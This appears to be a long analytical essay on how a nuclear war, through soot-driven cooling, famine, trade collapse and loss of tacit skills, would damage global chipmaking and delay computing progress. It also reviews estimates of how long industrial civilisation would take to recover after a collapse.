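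Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his collaborators have done much of the research that predicts severe cooling, and critics say their assumptions are too pessimistic. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a regional war and found only limited, brief cooling, with most of the soot staying low enough for weather to remove it. Jehn objects that the laboratory's data and code aren't easily available, so other researchers can't reproduce the result. He also concedes that many of the studies predicting severe cooling use the same underlying climate simulations, so the many papers may amount to only a few independent tests. Estimates of how well modern cities burn range from too low for nuclear winter to high enough to guarantee it.

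The National Academies' committee doesn't side with either camp. Congress requested its review, which covers the decades after a war but excludes radioactive fallout. The committee did no quantitative modelling of its own. It judges that historical city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed. Nobody knows how well modern fire brigades would cope, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain.

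The National Academies committee also questions what earlier studies assumed about the war itself. Some assumed that each side would fire its entire stockpile. The committee considers about half more plausible and expects military planners to favour targets outside cities, both of which would mean less soot. In a large war, the cooling might shrink by less than the soot does, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra sunlight. The committee's main proposal is for several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

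Jehn asks for the same kind of comparison in his review, which he wrote as a submission to the United Nations' independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to report in 2027. Until someone makes that comparison, severe cooling after a large attack on cities seems a serious possibility, but not an established one. *Nuclear Famine* (2022), from IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, states that a war using less than a twentieth of the world's weapons would crash the climate and food supplies, but the evidence on soot doesn't support that much certainty.

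### Famine

The best-known estimates of famine come from *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), by Xia, Robock and colleagues. They combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock for six wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its allies. The US-Russia war could starve as many as five billion people, according to AlterNet's *US-Russia nuclear war could push five billion people into starvation* (2022). Up to 200 million Americans starve in some of the India-Pakistan wars, even though no bombs fall on the United States, according to The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War*.

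These estimates assume that people do little to adapt. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops completely. In a study that Jehn summarises, Rivers and colleagues assume that trade continues and people switch quickly to other foods, and they find that many, perhaps all, of the deaths could be prevented. Seaweed, greenhouses and protein grown by microbes in tanks could replace some of the lost crops. But Xia and colleagues leave out fallout, extra ultraviolet light and the breakdown of supply chains, all of which could make the famine worse.

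Farmers could offset only part of the lost harvest by adapting. Pennsylvania State University researchers modelled maize at 38,572 locations and found that annual production could fall by as much as 87%, according to Gizmodo. Switching to varieties suited to short, cool seasons would raise output by about 10% compared with no adaptation, PreventionWeb reports, if farmers could get the seed. The world's food stores would last roughly nine months, but the coldest period would come two to three years after the war.

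Trade would probably shrink a great deal, though it might not stop. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used a network model of food trade in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* and found that a sharp loss of sunlight would cut imports by 50% to 100% in many countries. Damage to industry would make food scarcer still, because farmers need fertiliser and pesticides from factories. A shortage of these could cut harvests even where the climate was still good enough for farming.

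A famine on that scale would damage chipmaking for longer than the loss of some fabs would, because many engineers would die and many survivors would be growing or looking for food. Even a well-fed country might have no research budget left after paying for emergency food production. How many engineers kept working would depend partly on whether governments could ration food and persuade exporters to keep selling it. Jehn considers such political problems the main obstacle to feeding people, because he sees no physical reason humanity couldn't produce enough food.

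### Trade and finance

A factory in a country at peace can also stop if it can't buy or ship what it needs. Roughly 70% of international trade involves supply chains that cross several countries, according to Stoutland and colleagues, and many companies keep few spare parts because they order them as needed. The largest clusters of data centres and many of the leading financial centres are in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on American ones for protection. If banks there lost their records or power, a chipmaker with an intact fab might be unable to pay for chemicals.

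Backup copies and cloud services help banks survive small failures, but banks still need electricity and telecommunications. Insurance would be little help, because most standard policies have excluded war, including nuclear war, since 2001. Transport could also fail. Jehn combines a study of sea ice with a study of important ports and infers that several major ports would freeze in a nuclear winter.

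Researchers know less about this channel than about any of the others. In *End time economics*, Jehn says he knows of only one study that tries to model how a nuclear war would affect the world economy. In that study, Hochman and colleagues simulated a war between India and Pakistan that cools the world by 2 to 4°C. In the simulation, the world's supply of calories fell by 10% to 12%, and food prices rose sharply but soon came down as farmers switched from livestock to staple crops.

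The model changed only the harvests. It left out the bombs' damage to both countries and assumed that trade would continue as usual, so it excluded most of the ways an economy might break down. Jehn doubts that this type of model can predict sudden collapses, because it calculates the prices at which supply matches demand among rational buyers and sellers, and largely leaves out panic.

Connections between countries can also speed recovery. The National Academies point out that trade and communications give a damaged region access to outside help, though other regions must still be able to provide it.

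### Which chipmakers would each war hit?

The damage to chipmaking depends much more on where a war happens than on how many weapons it involves. The two modelled wars would largely miss the five economies with most of the world's wafer capacity.

| War | Main chipmaking economies at risk of attack | Estimated fall in industrial output |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | None | 5% in India, 22% in Pakistan |
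| United States and Russia | United States | 58% in each country, at least 20% worldwide |
| United States and China | China and the United States, possibly Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | No estimate from Blouin and colleagues |

The United States has roughly a tenth of the world's wafer capacity. If a war with Russia destroyed all of it and nothing else changed, about nine-tenths of the world's capacity would remain, including the most advanced fabs, which are in Taiwan. But those fabs rely on American design software and machines, and a wider war could also reach the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based.

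A war between the United States and China could do far more harm to computing, even with fewer warheads. Fighting over Taiwan could reach most of the places that make advanced chips, since Japan and South Korea both host American forces. Companies in one industry often build their plants close together. Jehn cites a briefing by the British non-profit Article 36, which argues that a single explosion could therefore disrupt a whole sector of a national economy. So the National Academies' four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, can't be ranked by their harm to chipmaking without knowing where the warheads fall.

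A war elsewhere could still disrupt East Asian fabs by causing food shortages. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan import much of their food, and the National Academies expect the largest effects on farming in temperate areas north of 30°N, which include Japan, South Korea and much of China. Deeper ground frost would also probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere, according to a 2026 study that Jehn cites. A fab that relied on the affected pipes would lose its water too.

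### Would a 20% fall mean delay or regression?

A 20% fall in world industrial output would probably delay computing progress rather than halt it, if every industry shrinks by about the same amount. American industrial output fell by roughly half between 1929 and 1932 and had regained its old level by 1937. In the simple model of chip research, losing 20% of research effort would slow growth in density from 35% a year to 28%. If effort then resumed growing at 7% a year, the industry would end up about three years behind. A worldwide loss of 58% would put it about twelve years behind. A decade of nuclear winter in which nobody could afford research would add roughly ten years to either delay.

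The Depression is an optimistic comparison for nuclear war because it left factories standing. Germany and Japan had to rebuild theirs after World War II, and with outside help they were considerable economic powers again within ten years (Econlib).

Cold War researchers studied recovery in far more detail, but their estimates vary widely. Stoutland and colleagues count more than 30 studies from the 1950s to the 1980s. In one of them, Dresch and Baum (1973) modelled a 500-megaton attack and projected that American national income would return to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years. A 1987 review for the US government concluded that recovery from even a large war could take only a few years. A 1982 report from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave 40 or 50 years as a more reasonable estimate, if recovery was possible at all.

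Much of the disagreement is about government. Survivors have to restart production before they run out of food and fuel. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment (copy on Atomic Archive), warned that failing to do so in the Soviet Union could cause as many deaths as the attack itself. Most of the optimistic studies assumed that courts, property rights and markets would still work. Hill and Gardiner included social and political responses in their 1979 model, which Stoutland and colleagues describe, and found that the surviving factories might not be enough for recovery if government functioned badly.

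The other disagreement is about bottlenecks, or whether losing one industry would stop the rest. In 1987, researchers at MIT modelled an attack on the American energy industry with 240 weapons, less than 1% of the US arsenal at the time. In their model, the loss of refineries and other energy plants stopped transport, most Americans starved, and the survivors lived at a near-medieval level for decades. An under secretary of defense disagreed, saying that the country could recover from all-out war in two to four years. The MIT result may be too bleak, since it depends on how quickly people find substitutes for the missing fuel. Still, it shows how a limited attack could cause regression if it destroyed something that every other industry needed.

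Chipmaking could regress in this way even if world output fell by only 20%. That figure is an average over all industry, and most factories make things that other factories can also make. If the war destroyed the only supplier of something that every leading-edge fab needs, production of the best chips would stop once stocks ran out, even while steel and cement recovered. The models can't show how long that would last, because they don't follow individual suppliers. They are even less useful for judging whether a halt would be permanent, because most nuclear winter simulations end after 15 to 20 years.

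## What the chip supply chain depends on

To find out which suppliers a fab can't do without, analysts break chipmaking down into its inputs and trace where each one comes from.

### How analysts map the chain

A chip fab needs as many as 300 inputs, including wafers, chemicals and gases, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by a consulting firm and the American chip industry's trade association. The fab processes these inputs with more than 50 classes of machine, most of which contain hundreds of subsystems, such as lasers and optics.

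Analysts count the companies and countries that supply each input. Varas and colleagues found more than 50 points in the chain where one region had over 65% of the world market. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* also finds that critical inputs come from a few regions, and Rabobank's *Mapping global supply chains* looks for choke points at each production step.

The last task is to estimate how long a replacement would take. If a plant can't start without all its inputs, then roughly

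time to resume = time to set up the plant + longest wait for any input

Each input has inputs of its own, so the delays can add up. Suppose a region needs five years to learn to make lithography lenses, another 18 months to build a machine around them, and two years to install the machine and tune the fab. Even if it can buy everything else immediately, the region will wait eight and a half years.

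A supplier with a large market share may still be easy to replace. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes press reports that the price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. Chipmakers found plenty of alternatives within a week, so panic buying probably caused most of the increase. Replacing ASML would be far harder, because no other company has ever sold a machine that prints chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

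### Who makes what

No region has the whole chip supply chain, according to *The Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, by the European think tank interface. American companies design chips and send the designs to Taiwanese foundries, which make chips for other firms. The foundries buy machines, chemicals and wafers from the United States, Europe and Japan.

The table gives each economy's main role. The wafer figures are OECD data for September 2025, in millions of wafers a month, adjusted to a standard eight-inch size. Logic chips include processors. "Advanced" means made with a process below 20 nanometres. The American shares come from Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), and the Dutch workforce figure comes from ChipNL CC's *More Than One Success Story*.

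| Economy | Main role | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced logic chips | 1.55 million wafers a month, the most of any economy |
| South Korea | Memory chips | 4.58 million, the most of any economy |
| United States | Design, software and machines | 51% of chip design, 68% of design software and licensed designs, 47% of equipment, 10% of wafer fabrication |
| China | Older logic chips | 4.23 million, the most of any economy |
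| Japan | Memory, older logic, materials and machines | 2.21 million for memory, 1.24 million for older logic |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Sole source of EUV machines; more than 58,000 people in the chip sector |

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chipmaking vary widely depending on what they count. In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make chips below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%, according to Varas and colleagues. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book promoted on a Taiwanese government site, gives Taiwan over 78% of the foundry market. But the OECD lists 48 fabs that can make advanced logic, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, which implies that Taiwan has about 45% of that capacity. The OECD's category is broader because it includes processes from around 2014 and the plants where Intel makes its own processors.

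The capacity data are estimates by industry analysts, and the OECD warns that they probably understate China's capacity. The *World Fab Forecast*, from the industry association SEMI, projects that China will have the world's largest installed capacity in both 2026 and 2027. Most of China's capacity is for older chips, which matter a great deal to a region that has lost its supply of the newest ones.

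The 1,326 fabs in production in 2025 can't all substitute for one another. A fab built for power chips can't switch to processors, and 96% of the fabs that can make advanced logic make nothing else.

### The scale thesis

Branwen argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that basic economics forces chip production into a few places. If so, any serious attempt to spread it out would raise prices and slow progress.

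One reason is the fixed cost of a new fab, which can be more than $30 billion at the leading edge, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. If a $30 billion fab makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, construction and equipment add $10,000 to the cost of each wafer. At half that volume, they add $20,000. A small country with its own fab would therefore pay far more per chip unless it could export.

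The other reason is learning by doing. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Suppose the fall is 20% and production is split equally among eight regions that don't share what they learn. Each region has three fewer doublings of experience, so its unit costs are nearly twice (1/0.8³) what they would be in a single industry. Quality can improve with volume too. The engineers who built an early computer at Princeton found that expensive vacuum tubes, sold as long-lasting, often broke more easily than ordinary ones made in larger numbers.

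Some of the forecasts in *Slowing Moore's Law* have turned out too pessimistic. The essay quotes Jurvetson's 2004 claim that a fab cost $3 billion and that the cost was doubling every three years. At that rate, a fab would now cost nearly $500 billion. The actual cost has risen about tenfold, doubling every six or seven years. The essay also mentions simple economic models in which new fabs stop being worth building between 2015 and 2025. They are still worth building. Foundries have earned net margins of about 21% over the past five years, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026), while spending about half their revenue on plant and equipment in 2022 and about a third in 2025.

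### New fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany

Since 2020, several governments have paid chipmakers to build factories outside Taiwan, which partly tests the scale thesis. TSMC owns or leads all three projects in the table.

| | Arizona | Kumamoto, Japan | Dresden, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction began | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Production began | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | Planned for late 2027 |
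| Cost | $65 billion for three fabs (2024 plan) | About $8.6 billion | More than €10 billion |
| First process | 4 nm | 12 to 28 nm | 12 to 28 nm |

TSMC built its Kumamoto plant faster than its Arizona plant, partly because the builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock. In Arizona, TSMC couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing the machines, so it postponed production by about a year and flew in technicians from Taiwan. Both plants depend on machines from the same few American, Japanese and Dutch firms. The first Arizona wafers for AI chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the stage in which a factory mounts and connects the finished chips. In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association expected China and Taiwan to keep the largest share of packaging and testing.

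Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. Branwen was right that dispersal raises costs, but the increase is modest. However, the Arizona fabs rely on TSMC's processes and decades of experience, so the increase reflects the cost of putting fabs in another country. A region that had lost contact with Taiwan would also have to redevelop much of that knowledge.

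Varas and colleagues estimated that a more complete separation, in which each region has its own full supply chain, would take at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The trade association behind the study wanted governments to keep trade open, so it had a reason to make self-sufficiency look expensive. Even if the estimate is right, the price increase isn't large compared with how fast chips improve. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, the increase would cancel 9 to 15 months of progress.

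Dividing the research would do much more harm than having separate factories, because it would slow progress every year rather than delay it once. In the simple model of chip research, if four regions each did a quarter of the present research and shared none of it, growth in chip density would at first fall from 35% a year to about 9%.

So far the new fabs have spread production only a little. Planned and unfinished fabs would add 81% to American capacity, 50% to Germany's and 41% to South Korea's, but only 10% to Taiwan's, according to a summary of the OECD data. They would raise American capacity for advanced logic from 54% of Taiwan's to 72%. The research firm TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of advanced output to fall to about 55% by 2030, SemiMedia reports. Most of the new investment is going to the economies that already lead, which fits Branwen's thesis, and the OECD suggests the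 present concentration may persist.

Big projects are also slow. Micron announced a complex of memory fabs in New York State in 2022. It has since broken ground on the $100 billion project but doesn't expect to increase production there until 2030, according to *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026).

### What losing Taiwan would cost

Varas and colleagues estimated that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost electronic device makers about $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, they thought other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the foundries' capacity. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in its first year, roughly 10% of world output, but that figure also includes other lost trade and financial turmoil.

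Three years seems too optimistic for replacing Taiwan's advanced logic capacity, which would take about 22 fabs of average size. At $30 billion each, they would cost about $650 billion, although some would need only older, cheaper processes. The first Arizona fab took more than three years to build, even with the full help of TSMC and its suppliers. Builders of 22 fabs would compete for the same machines, and ASML delivers only a few dozen EUV machines a year.

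More pessimistic estimates put the setback at a decade or more, mostly because tacit knowledge would be hard to replace. TSMC is unusually good at getting a high proportion of working chips from each wafer, and the people who know how to do this live mostly in Taiwan. If they died or couldn't leave, other companies would have to work out many of the same solutions themselves.

But the rest of the world would keep some leading-edge production, because Samsung and Intel make advanced chips in South Korea and the United States, though in smaller quantities and with some Taiwanese materials. Computing would get much more expensive for years, and the largest machines would stop growing. Progress would eventually resume as long as the toolmakers and the other chipmaking countries survived.

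### What real interruptions showed

The biggest recent interruption was the shortage that began in late 2020. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic and couldn't get chips when demand returned, so they built millions fewer cars. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an OECD working paper, finds that American and European dependence on foreign chips is largely in industries such as vehicles and machinery, so a loss of output in one Asian economy could cause shortages far outside electronics.

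The shortage did little visible harm to computing progress. World chip sales reached a record in 2021, and Nvidia announced the H100 the following year. The shortage arose because demand grew faster than factories could expand, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if production collapsed.

Physical damage has so far disrupted fabs only briefly. A fire at a Renesas plant in Japan in March 2021 cut the supply of car chips, and the plant took about three months to return to its previous output. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours. In both cases, suppliers, power and staff were available almost at once.

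The 2025 dispute over Nexperia shows how much harm losing cheap chips can do. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple components and packages many of them in China. After the Dutch government took control of the company, China blocked exports of those components, and Honda had to cut car production in North America within weeks.

Branwen's example of a longer setback is the flooding in Thailand in October 2011, which hit a production centre that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Manufacturers took until September 2012 to restore shipment volumes. Backblaze, a backup company, paid 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and as much as 6 cents afterwards, and didn't pay 4 cents again until September 2013.

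Hard drive prices never caught up with the old trend. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 26% from January 2015 to January 2017, compared with 45% in the two years to January 2011. *Slowing Moore's Law* treats this as evidence that progress is fragile, and it is a good reason not to assume that lost progress returns by itself. But Branwen measured the loss by assuming that prices would otherwise have halved every year, while Backblaze's costs had halved only about every 2.3 years before the floods. Mergers had also left just three manufacturers, and many buyers were switching to tablets. The floods clearly set progress back by about two years, but they probably don't explain most of the slowdown later in the decade.

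### What a region could still make

A region that lost access to EUV machines would have great trouble making chips below about 6 nanometres, but it could still make good computers. Nvidia's V100 processor used a 12-nanometre process, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on V100s in 2020.

Computation would cost much more. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 36 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100, which used a 16-nanometre process. Some of that gain comes from better designs, which engineers could apply to older processes. According to an article in Asterisk, Google's third-generation AI chip did two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100, despite using an older process. The article also says the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at 28 nanometres. If that is right, an older process would make transistors just as cheaply,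 but they would take up more space and use more power.

Losing all foreign equipment would hurt more. A fab could keep its existing machines running with parts from broken ones, but its output would shrink each year. Processes of 40 nanometres and below need immersion lithography, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell these machines in quantity. Without either, a region with good engineers might manage 65 nanometres, the standard of about 2006. Russia's own machine only reaches 350 nanometres, so some regions would fall much further back. Even the United States, with nearly half of the world's equipment sales, has no large maker of lithography machines.

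Unreliable electricity would stop most of the remaining chip production. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab in Japan dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant needed two days to return to full operation and lost a fifth of its output for the quarter. A 13-minute outage at a Toshiba fab in June 2019 cut the world's flash memory output that quarter by about 16%. A fab can generate its own power, and Branwen estimates that a 60-megawatt power plant would cost at most $420 million in 2012 dollars, a small sum compared with the cost of the fab. Getting fuel for the power plant after a catastrophe would be harder.

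People could make crude chips by hand. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, with features about as large as those on Intel's first processor in 1971. He still depended on an industrial society, because he bought his chemicals and used salvaged equipment.

### How long existing chips would last

In one thought experiment that circulated among programmers, the world stops making processors. By year 15, the internet has broken up into private links. By year 30, ordinary people have only vintage machines, because old chips with thick wiring outlast new ones.

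The main wear in this story is electromigration, in which current gradually pushes metal atoms along a chip's wires until one breaks. Engineers estimate a wire's life with Black's equation:

lifetime = A × J^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

J is the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A, n and E depend on the metal and the design. With typical values of n = 2 and E = 0.8 electronvolts, halving the current makes a wire last four times as long, and cooling the chip from 85°C to 55°C makes it last about 11 times as long. Survivors could therefore make processors last much longer by running them slowly and keeping them cool. A chip that is switched off undergoes almost no electromigration.

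Other parts usually fail first. Many electronic devices start to develop faults after 10 to 15 years, often because capacitors leak or dry out, and a technician can replace those if spares exist. Flash memory slowly loses data without power. Large AI machines are more delicate. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the processors would fail in a year if every fault were permanent, though some probably needed only a restart.

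If 5% of working computers failed beyond repair each year, half of a billion machines would be gone after 13 or 14 years, and more than 200 million would still work after 30. Failure rates rise with age, so this estimate is probably too high, but people could also combine parts from several broken machines. A society could plausibly keep some computers running for a generation or two, long enough to use them to help design and control new factories.

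The least plausible part of the thought experiment is that nobody restarts production in all that time. Engineers took 32 years to get from the first transistor in 1947 to the Motorola 68000, the processor in the first Apple Macintosh, and they had to discover nearly everything themselves. Their successors could copy the results and might still have some of the 244 fabs that the OECD counts as able to make older logic chips. Production would stop for more than 30 years only if something also kept people from rebuilding, such as prolonged hunger, a lack of electricity or the death of nearly everyone with the necessary skills.

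## Lost technologies and the time recovery takes

Societies have lost useful technologies, sometimes even when they could still see finished examples. The Romans used concrete to build the Pantheon and the Colosseum, which are still standing, but Rodriguez notes that people mostly lost the ability to build with it until 1824. She also cites the people of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, who forgot how to make seaworthy canoes and couldn't leave for generations.

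### Why the hardest skills go first

One explanation is that complicated skills need a large pool of people to learn from. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) models a group in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A large group is more likely to contain someone who outdoes the master. The average skill changes each generation by

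change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary.

Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β. The threshold is about 620 people at a ratio of 7 and about 1,670 at a ratio of 8. A group that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 people would therefore keep improving at a skill with a ratio of 7 but gradually lose one with a ratio of 8.

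Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. They had around 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and disappeared some 3,500 years ago. Their stone tools improved slightly in the same period, which fits the model because a smaller pool of people can still sustain simpler skills.

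Other archaeologists dispute both the model and the history. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues point out that the link between population and skill disappears if learners copy only their parents or do what most people do. People can also make up for a shortage of good teachers by practising more. As for the history, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that found Tasmanians still made clothes, canoes and stone tools more complex than the bone tools they had lost.

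Henrich has a good answer to the point about parents. He had already considered it in his original paper, as he, Boyd and colleagues note in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. If learners copy the best person in a fraction p of cases and their parents otherwise, the rate of change is multiplied by p, but the threshold stays the same. The link disappears only if nobody ever copies the best person.

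Tests of whether larger populations have more complex technology have given mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. However, *Expanding the causal menu* describes surveys of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of food shortages predicted toolkits better than population density did. Henrich and his co-authors object that many of these tests use census figures, which miss people who learn from neighbouring groups.

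Fay and colleagues ran an experiment in which 543 students made paper planes, most of them in chains of eight generations. When each student saw one earlier plane, flight distances grew by 1.21 metres over the eight generations. When they saw two or four, distances didn't clearly improve, perhaps because the students had too much to remember. An experiment with at most four examples can't tell us much about a pool of thousands, but it suggests that having more teachers helps little when learners can't take in what they are shown.

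Vaesen and colleagues later clarified in their *Reply to Henrich et al* that population size could play some role, and that they objected only to using it to explain the archaeological record, so Henrich's formula may still be applied cautiously to chips. In the formula, losing 90% of a pool lowers the highest ratio it can sustain by 2.3, whatever the pool's original size. A million people could sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 14.4, and 100,000 people up to about 12.1. A disaster on that scale would therefore destroy the hardest skills and leave most of the others.

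For chipmaking, the population that matters is the people who practise a particular skill, perhaps only a few hundred engineers. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, find in a model that specialised groups can accumulate more knowledge in total but lose it more easily, because few people hold each part. Skills can also be lost through lack of practice. *Use it or lose it*, which models whether Neanderthals relied on wildfires to light their campfires, concludes that keeping an existing skill is at least as hard as inventing a new one. Survivors who used salvaged processors for thirty years would have little reason to practise making new ones.

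### A computer without known successors

The Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator from the second or first century BC, is a striking example of lost computing technology. Divers recovered it in 1901 from an ancient shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. It had at least 30 gears, and its user turned a handle to find the positions of the Sun and Moon and the dates of possible eclipses. Historians know of no comparably complex device until the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe.

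Gearing simpler than the Antikythera mechanism's survived. A Byzantine sundial from around 500 AD has a small geared calendar, and the scholar al-Biruni described a similar device about five centuries later. More complex machines may have existed too, since Cicero mentions devices like the Antikythera mechanism and people often melted down old bronze. The craft could therefore have lasted much longer than the surviving objects suggest.

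If the craft did die out early, the fall of Rome can't be the reason, because no machine of that complexity survives from the empire's most prosperous centuries either. It more likely died out because only a few workshops ever made such machines, for a few rich customers. The deaths of several craftsmen, or a change in fashion, could then have ended it without any wider disaster. Modern chips have billions of users, so a change in fashion doesn't threaten them, but only a few manufacturers make the machines that print the best ones.

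### Bomb designers and Fogbank

A modern industry can also lose skills that it has written down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers had textbooks, test data and powerful computer programs, but the programs only approximated a real explosion, and it took judgement to know when to trust them. New designers gained that judgement by working with experienced ones and comparing their predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for a generation, nuclear weapons could in an important sense be "uninvented".

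They also compared how long countries took to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project took just under three years, from August 1942 to July 1945. The Soviet Union had detailed designs from its spies and knew that the bomb worked, but it still took four years after Hiroshima. Britain had sent physicists to Los Alamos, but it took more than five years after deciding in January 1947 to build a bomb. War damage and uranium shortages explain some of this, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. It does show that plans may save much less time than one would expect. But all these programmes succeeded, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge causes delay more often than permanent loss.

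Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, is a more recent example. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, it found that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility and followed the available records, but the product had faults. They eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity that nobody had known was in one of the original ingredients. The new plant's cleaning process was removing that impurity.

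According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank while at peace, with a large budget and some of the original makers still alive to answer questions. Several steps in making a chip might depend on something equally obscure. A fab's engineers would have one advantage over the makers of Fogbank, because they could see at once whether each chip worked.

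### Jehn's 5,000 years

If a catastrophe destroyed industry as well as skills, the survivors would have much more to rebuild. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) estimates how long recovery would take by dividing history into three transitions and adding up how long each typically took.

| Transition | Main evidence | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | Population declines over 30,000 years, and the spread of farming in the Near East | 2,000 years |
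| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | Histories of 23 regions | 2,500 years |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | Share of workers in farming since 1300 | 500 years |

Jehn estimates that recovery would take about 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He calls this an educated guess, and the evidence differs for each step. For the first step, inventing farming, he uses radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population. Most ancient population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. But a population can recover without changing how it gets its food, so these figures are only loosely related to how long that step would take.

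The last step, from farming to industry, matters most for computing, because many survivors of a nuclear war would already know how to farm. The share of workers in agriculture began to fall around 1500, and 300 years of slow change were followed by 200 of rapid industrial growth. Jehn notes that China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but he doesn't expect survivors to match this, because China could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. This seems too pessimistic, because survivors could read about machines and take old ones apart, even if they couldn't buy them from abroad. Their position would be somewhere between England's in 1500 and China's when it industrialised.

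Jehn's total also assumes that each step happens. He thinks early farming societies would probably develop into complex states again, because this happened independently in several parts of the world. He is much less sure that industry would develop again, because it arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

### Rodriguez's faster estimate

Rodriguez starts from the same single industrial revolution but treats it as a chance event. If the right conditions come together at random, on average once every 10,000 years after farming begins, the wait would have a 90% chance of being between 500 and 30,000 years. If Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early by luck, the average wait could be 90,000 years.

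She then divides these averages by a factor for everything survivors would inherit. Her best-case range is 100 to 3,700 years and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000. The factor is the product of five guesses:

| What differs the second time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
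| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives 2.7, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Most of the acceleration comes from the guess about institutions, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the combined factor would be between 0.5 and 9, and the best-case range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The recovery she estimates is faster than Jehn's only if survivors keep something like the scientific method and the rule of law.

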